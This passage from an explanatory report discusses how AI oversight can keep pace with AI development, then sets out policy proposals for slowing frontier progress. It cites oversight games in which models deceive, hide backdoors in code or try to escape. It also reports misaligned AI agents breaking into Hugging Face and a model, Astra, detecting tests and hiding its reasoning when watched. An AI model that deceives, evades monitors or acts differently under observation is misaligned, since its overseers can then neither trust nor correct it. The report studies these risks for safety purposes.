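They found that when an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the code in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. That person had approved the agent's account of the code without establishing that the code worked. If this is typical, the quality of the review depends mostly on the agent, as it does at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI tools came to review most changes.

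### When the overseer is weaker

An AI reviewer can work as fast as the system it reviews, but it must also be capable enough to recognise a bad action, and faster review does not give it that ability. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways that weaker overseers, human or AI, can supervise more capable systems.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. From the results they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

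| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two stronger models is arguing for the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would get 50% by tossing a coin, so its result is not directly comparable with the much lower results for the other games. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The effect of extra ability also differed between games. In Debate, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not, which is what an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote hidden faults that worked, though those faults were no harder to find.

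These estimates already allow for a method that might narrow the gap, called nested oversight. People start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model to oversee the next, and so on. Each step is easier than one large jump, but every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the target is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally able. The formula that Engels and colleagues use then gives:

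| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work much better than one, but eight work worse than four, and even the best plan fails two-thirds of the time. If the game gave the overseer no advantage over an equally capable opponent, extra steps would not help.

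The speed of development matters again if companies repeat this process for every generation of models. If each check has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them have worked falls below half after seven generations. Seven generations take three and a half years if a new one arrives every six months, but fourteen months if one arrives every two months.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the games were simple, the models are now old, and they deceived because the researchers told them to. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production, so evidence from real work is lacking.

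A later result suggests that some failures of AI overseers have little to do with ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on the narrow task of noticing when a value was the wrong kind for the requested field. A 20-line program could do this perfectly, but the models hardly did better than chance, and the more capable ones showed no clear advantage. With only nine models, the test could have missed a moderate effect of ability. After adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind, the researchers found that the models reached 99.7% and 100%. People can evidently improve some AI reviewers a great deal by telling them what to look for, provided they know it themselves.

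### Reviewers with the same blind spots

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second AI reviewer helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two reviewers that each miss 8% of bad outputs would together miss only 0.64%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. Across ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

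n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these ten judges the answer is about 3.5. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, the two reviewers that each miss 8% would both miss nearly 5%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Better reviewers make fewer mistakes, but a second reviewer of the same quality catches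 a smaller share of those that remain. A reviewer can also share errors with the model it reviews.

Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones can make the judges' errors more independent, but it doesn't necessarily make their majority vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of the three strongest models alone (93.3%), because the weaker models also made more errors.

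Human reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent of an AI reviewer's either. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six (5%), well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both. Tests, formal proofs and simple programs like the 20-line check are more promising additions to an AI reviewer because they work differently.

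### Who reviews the reviewer

In a post that Bodkin and colleagues quote, an OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. An old objection to this approach is that if people need an AI reviewer because they cannot keep up with an AI system, they cannot keep up with the reviewer either. By the same reasoning, each reviewer needs another, so the chain either never ends or ends with an AI that nobody checks or a person who is too slow.

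People can oversee an AI reviewer by measuring how often it is wrong, whereas the argument assumes that someone has to check each of its decisions. Hospital laboratories regularly test their machines with samples of known values instead of repeating every blood test by hand. People can likewise give an AI reviewer 1,000 cases to which they know the answers, and check a random sample of its real decisions. This takes the same amount of work whether the reviewer makes a million decisions a day or a billion, so a person can have enough time to oversee the last reviewer in the chain.

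Whether this still counts as human oversight depends on what that person can find out and do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they watch a system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it when necessary. The paper treats both as human oversight if the overseers have the relevant information, notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that works in the situation.

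An engineer who receives a weekly report that 99% of actions were safe may meet none of these conditions. If the AI reviewer produced that figure, the figure leaves out everything the reviewer missed. The engineer needs test results that do not depend on the reviewer, and must be able to switch the reviewer off or send its work back to people. Meta partly meets this requirement, since it can pause automatic approval for any use that causes an incident. A company must also be willing to use such controls. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and points out that a company may have the staff and tools but decide that using them costs too much.

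Even good systemic oversight leaves two difficulties. An error rate is an average, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible act, and people still need to set limits on such acts in advance. People also have to know the right answers to the test cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI safety research they often won't. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a future model will be safe takes judgement, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong.

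Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research that shows the next to be safe. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. The AIs doing the research also share training data and methods, so a hundred studies that agree may all contain the same mistake. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but here the first sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous model. This is an argument about future systems rather than an empirical finding, but it gives a specific reason to doubt the assumption that the steps in nested oversight are independent.

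Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI-produced work to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They want to test how well people understand a sample of this work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI-assisted research, such as an experiment or a change in how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis. Those people would need to understand the design thoroughly and have a good grasp of the results. They would not have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, because nobody in the industry can fully do that.

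Random audits suit this purpose because poor understanding is probably common. If a team could not explain one in five of its projects, ten random audits would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. The need for audits is plausible because Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work. "Leading" means that a person supervises and approves the work, which does not require understanding it. Under the proposal, a failed audit would halt the project and any release that relied on it until staff could explain the work. This would prevent the company from developing AI faster than its staff could understand it. No company is known to have adopted such audits, so their effect is untested.

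## Slowing AI development: speed limits and capability limits

If people cannot make oversight fast enough, they can try to slow the development of AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to have that option, and by the end of November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed ways to use it. People call most of these proposals "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, and that opponents therefore attack measures nobody wants while supporters promise benefits that may never come.

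### Three kinds of rule

A speed limit restricts how fast capability may rise. A fixed capability limit bars developers from exceeding a stated level, while a conditional one bars them only until safety reaches a matching standard.

Suppose regulators could measure capability in levels. A speed limit would allow, for example, no more than one new level a year, and a temporary pause would set that limit to zero. A fixed capability limit would ban anyone from ever building a level-10 model, while a conditional one would ban it only until monitors catch 99% of the model's dangerous acts.

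A speed limit addresses the concern that institutions need more time. If it makes the doubling time twice as long, it helps a slow legislature as much as halving its response lag would. A conditional limit addresses the concern that safety research is behind, and a fixed limit addresses the concern that some AI would be too powerful to control however long everyone prepared.

Suppose people can oversee models up to level 3, and research raises that limit by one level a year. If the best models start at level 0 and gain four levels a year, they pass the limit after one year. At two levels a year they would pass it after three years, so halving the pace triples the time available. At one level a year they would never pass it.

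Suppose nobody can oversee a model above level 5, however much research they do. Models that gain one level a year will pass level 5 after five years. A speed limit can delay this, but only a capability limit can prevent it. Nobody knows whether there is a level beyond which oversight is impossible, or where it is.

### What Anthropic has proposed and done

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried about the break-in at Hugging Face by a group of misaligned AI agents. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

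Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training but gave no figure for how fast progress should be.

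Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's call for a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This is a speed limit because it delays each generation but does not cap how capable models can eventually become. Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security, which is a conditional capability limit.

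As an experiment, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in capabilities research.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the security and safety standards it requires before training. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay is therefore closest to a conditional limit, but it applies to a single training run, and Anthropic decides when it has met the condition.

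### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI's proposals concern capability levels more than speed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes conditional capability limits, which all developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes down.

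He would define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that it did not see in training. If the model gives the tokens that really come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

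Perplexity has the advantage of saturating more slowly than most tests, but Pachocki acknowledges that it misses improvements made after pretraining, including the reasoning that has made models so much more capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed one of the largest advances so far. Pachocki and his colleagues want to use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

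Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each has its own data and divides text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief makes this objection in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. No model can reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and the actual minimum is unknown. Pachocki expects small reductions in perplexity near that minimum to mean larger increases in intelligence, so regulators could not space their thresholds evenly.

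Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains two principles. One, like Pachocki's, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The other would set an evolving limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

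This relative limit is also conditional, because it could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. But a successful alignment test might not be enough to raise it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expected monitoring and alignment to limit progress first, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should be. Neither principle restricts speed, so a company that met the conditions could advance to the permitted level at any speed.

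Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would set a permanent limit by outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Proposal | Kind of rule | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal wait | Speed limit | 14 days |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | Speed limit | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides |
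| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Conditional limit on one training run | At least six weeks, and better security and alignment |
| Amodei's thresholds | Conditional capability limit | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| Pachocki's shared limits | Conditional capability limit | A milestone in monitoring |
| Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people | Conditional capability limit | More confidence in safety, or greater human ability |
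| Casar and Sanders' bill | Fixed capability limit | Nothing |

OpenAI's Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or name a penalty for breaking the limits. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

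### How much a waiting period slows progress

Suppose each generation of models takes four months, and a new rule adds a three-month wait during which all progress stops. A generation then takes seven months, so the pace falls to about 57% of what it was.

Real waiting periods don't block everything. Let G be the length of a generation without the rule, w the length of the wait, and f the share of normal progress that continues during it. The company does wf months' worth of work while it waits, so a generation takes

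G + w(1 − f)

For the four-month generation and the three-month wait, this gives:

| Progress that continues during the wait | Length of a generation | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 57% |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 73% |
| 80% | 4.6 months | 87% |
| 95% | 4.15 months | 96% |

Under Amodei's rule, researchers could keep working with the previous model. If the new model is only slightly better at research, f is close to 1 and the wait delays them little. The rule slows a company most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous. However, it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by making many small improvements.

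Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such rules. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, however small, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks.

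These results are very uncertain. They come from a group that wants a much stronger slowdown, but the simple formula also gives modest numbers. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations remain once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

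### Why six weeks may become two or three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay of a training run by at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate implies that about 94% of progress towards those capabilities continues during the delay.

The gap is so large because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep testing new methods, preparing data and improving existing models, with help from those models. When pretraining starts in January, it should benefit from six more weeks of research. Similarly, if a car maker stops its assembly line for six weeks but keeps its design office open, this year's car is six weeks late, but next year's design may be ready almost on time. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every generation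 of models.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since the next Claude may reach customers six weeks late, which matters commercially, even though the research that leads to dangerous capabilities is delayed by only a few days.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven years of one person's work, and they may fix problems that would have ended up in the model with a November start. That is a reason to delay a particular model, but it isn't evidence that the delay slows AI progress much.

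Restricting the inputs to research could have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. For an illustrative company that starts at 64%, they estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A cap leaves all the company's researchers and models with fewer experiments to work with, whereas a waiting period restricts only the newest model.

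*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows why computing power might matter so much. In its model, time horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and the experiments needed to find better algorithms also take computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a doubling time of 129 days would become 258. Many supporters of pacing worry that AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, which the model assumes cannot happen.

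In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a compute cap but would ideally combine it with a deployment lag, which would let researchers use only older models. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the lag may work better in the long run because it would provide lasting structural benefits. elifland and romeo also consider a freeze, which would bar models above a certain capability from doing AI research. This is a capability limit on only one use of AI, since companies could still build such models and sell them for other work.

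### Whether anyone can tell that a condition is met

A conditional limit requires somebody to decide when safety has caught up and progress can resume, though it seems to need no estimate of the right speed. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to agree, and might officially approve dangerous models.

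The effect of a conditional limit depends on who has the burden of proof, as OpenAI's release of Astra illustrates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a strict conditional limit, Astra would have failed because the company must demonstrate safety, but a weaker version that requires regulators to demonstrate danger would have allowed the release.

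Westover also thinks that a conditional limit may take effect too late, and compares it to planning to stop a car just before a cliff. This is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 isn't enough in that situation, and the driver has to stop.

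The right limits depend on whether developers can recognize a point of no return before AI reaches it. If they can, slowing down and then stopping would work, so a speed limit could be combined with a capability limit. If nobody can, the capability limit has to be set well below where anyone thinks that point is. Pachocki's forecast suggests that a limit conditional on adequate alignment and monitoring could hold up progress for a long time. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could begin as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring will improve fast enough to allow all of them.

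### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone may lose its position to one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI (2025) reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. Altman and Brockman describe this as a real competitive disadvantage and complain that they don't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A law covering every American company would largely remove this disadvantage within the United States.

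A US speed limit on AI development would not bind China. Suppose the United States leads by seven months of progress and both countries are advancing at the same pace. If the United States slows to four sevenths of that pace and China does not slow, the US lead shrinks by three sevenths of a month every month and disappears after about 16 months.

But China's pace partly depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders closely. Following lets them learn from the outputs of American models, published ideas, and methods that others have already proven. If China's pace fell by half as much as America's, the lead in the example would last almost 33 months.

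Giving up computing power may also reduce a company's capabilities less than expected. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that halves its computing power loses only about a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American development would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a forecast about how Chinese companies would respond, and nobody has tested it with a real slowdown.

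Amodei wants tighter controls on chips so that the United States has room to slow down, but he considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, because Amodei's argument about China applies only to the United States pausing alone.

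Such an agreement looked distant in 2026. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. In September, however, the White House took modest steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. Governments also have some leverage, because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, as *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* points out.

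### What verification would need to observe

Outsiders can tell whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has trained one or is using it for research, so they have to take Anthropic's word that pretraining will not begin before January. The evidence an inspector would need depends on the rule being enforced.

To check that a company observes a waiting period, inspectors need to know when training ended and which model does each piece of research afterwards. They could learn both from the company's logs of requests to its models, if they can confirm that the logs are complete. They also have to look for ways around the rule, such as training a smaller model to imitate the new one. The purpose of the research may be the hardest thing to check. Anthropic's waiting period covers only research that aims to improve capabilities, but a software tool that the new model writes for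 a safety team could speed up everyone else's experiments too.

To check that a company is complying with a cap on computing power, inspectors need to know its total computing power and how much goes to each use. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures regularly and independent auditors to verify them. An auditor could compare the total with the company's purchases of chips and electricity, but would still have to check that work labelled "serving customers" really serves them.

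A capability limit requires a test that outsiders run on data the company has not seen, covering unreleased models as well as public ones. OpenAI's perplexity figures do not meet this standard because they are based on private code. Inspectors must also be able to test whether the safety condition holds and whether the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

Embedded evaluators could do much of this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks and expects them to check a company's practices at the level of "nuts and bolts". OpenAI has also agreed to admit them. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not yet given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research show the same conflict.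 If evaluators can see everything but publish little, the public still has to trust them.

Verification between countries is harder, since governments would not readily let each other's inspectors into their data centres. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement.

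### Postponed benefits and mistaken rules

Slowing AI postpones its benefits as well as its dangers. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, include new cures and abundant robotic labour among those benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors found a cure for a few years later, so Amodei knows the harm a delay of that length can do.

People could keep using existing AI during a slowdown. The Semafor column *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, provided that companies built more data centres. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that cuts capability research raises the share of its computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%, which could make existing AI cheaper or easier to get. But a long slowdown would still delay benefits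 that only better models could provide, such as cures for some illnesses, so supporters have to show that the reduction in risk is worth the delay.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan would entrench the leading companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that only large firms can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and keep others out. A rule that applies only to frontier models would spare most small companies, and in one respect a capability limit hurts the leaders most, because it gives their rivals time to catch up. But a newcomer that reaches the frontier would face the full cost of compliance. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules, neither of which helps the leading companies much.

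Le Pogam also objects that everything would depend on a regulator who might be mistaken or abuse the power to stop a company. Fist and colleagues share some of this concern and aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They would therefore target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid creating an agency that could concentrate power in a few companies. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather have a government make them than companies that profit from the outcome.

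Regulators can also fail by being too easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz worries that companies could game the risk reports in Amodei's plan. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one as its real policy.

### Using the time

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents, and studying them to learn about today's dangers would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

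A slowdown can leave people with less time when they need it most. During a pause on training, companies could accumulate chips and ideas, then make up much of the lost progress within months of resuming. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore prefers brakes that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time. If governments learn that a dangerous period is near, they can raise the cap more slowly.

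Supporters of a slowdown disagree most about how much time is enough. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

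If Amodei is right, American rules alone might be enough, though even a year or two of full delay would use up a six- or seven-month lead unless China also slowed down. If Lifland is right, no national speed limit could last long enough, and the American pause would mainly help to get an agreement with China.
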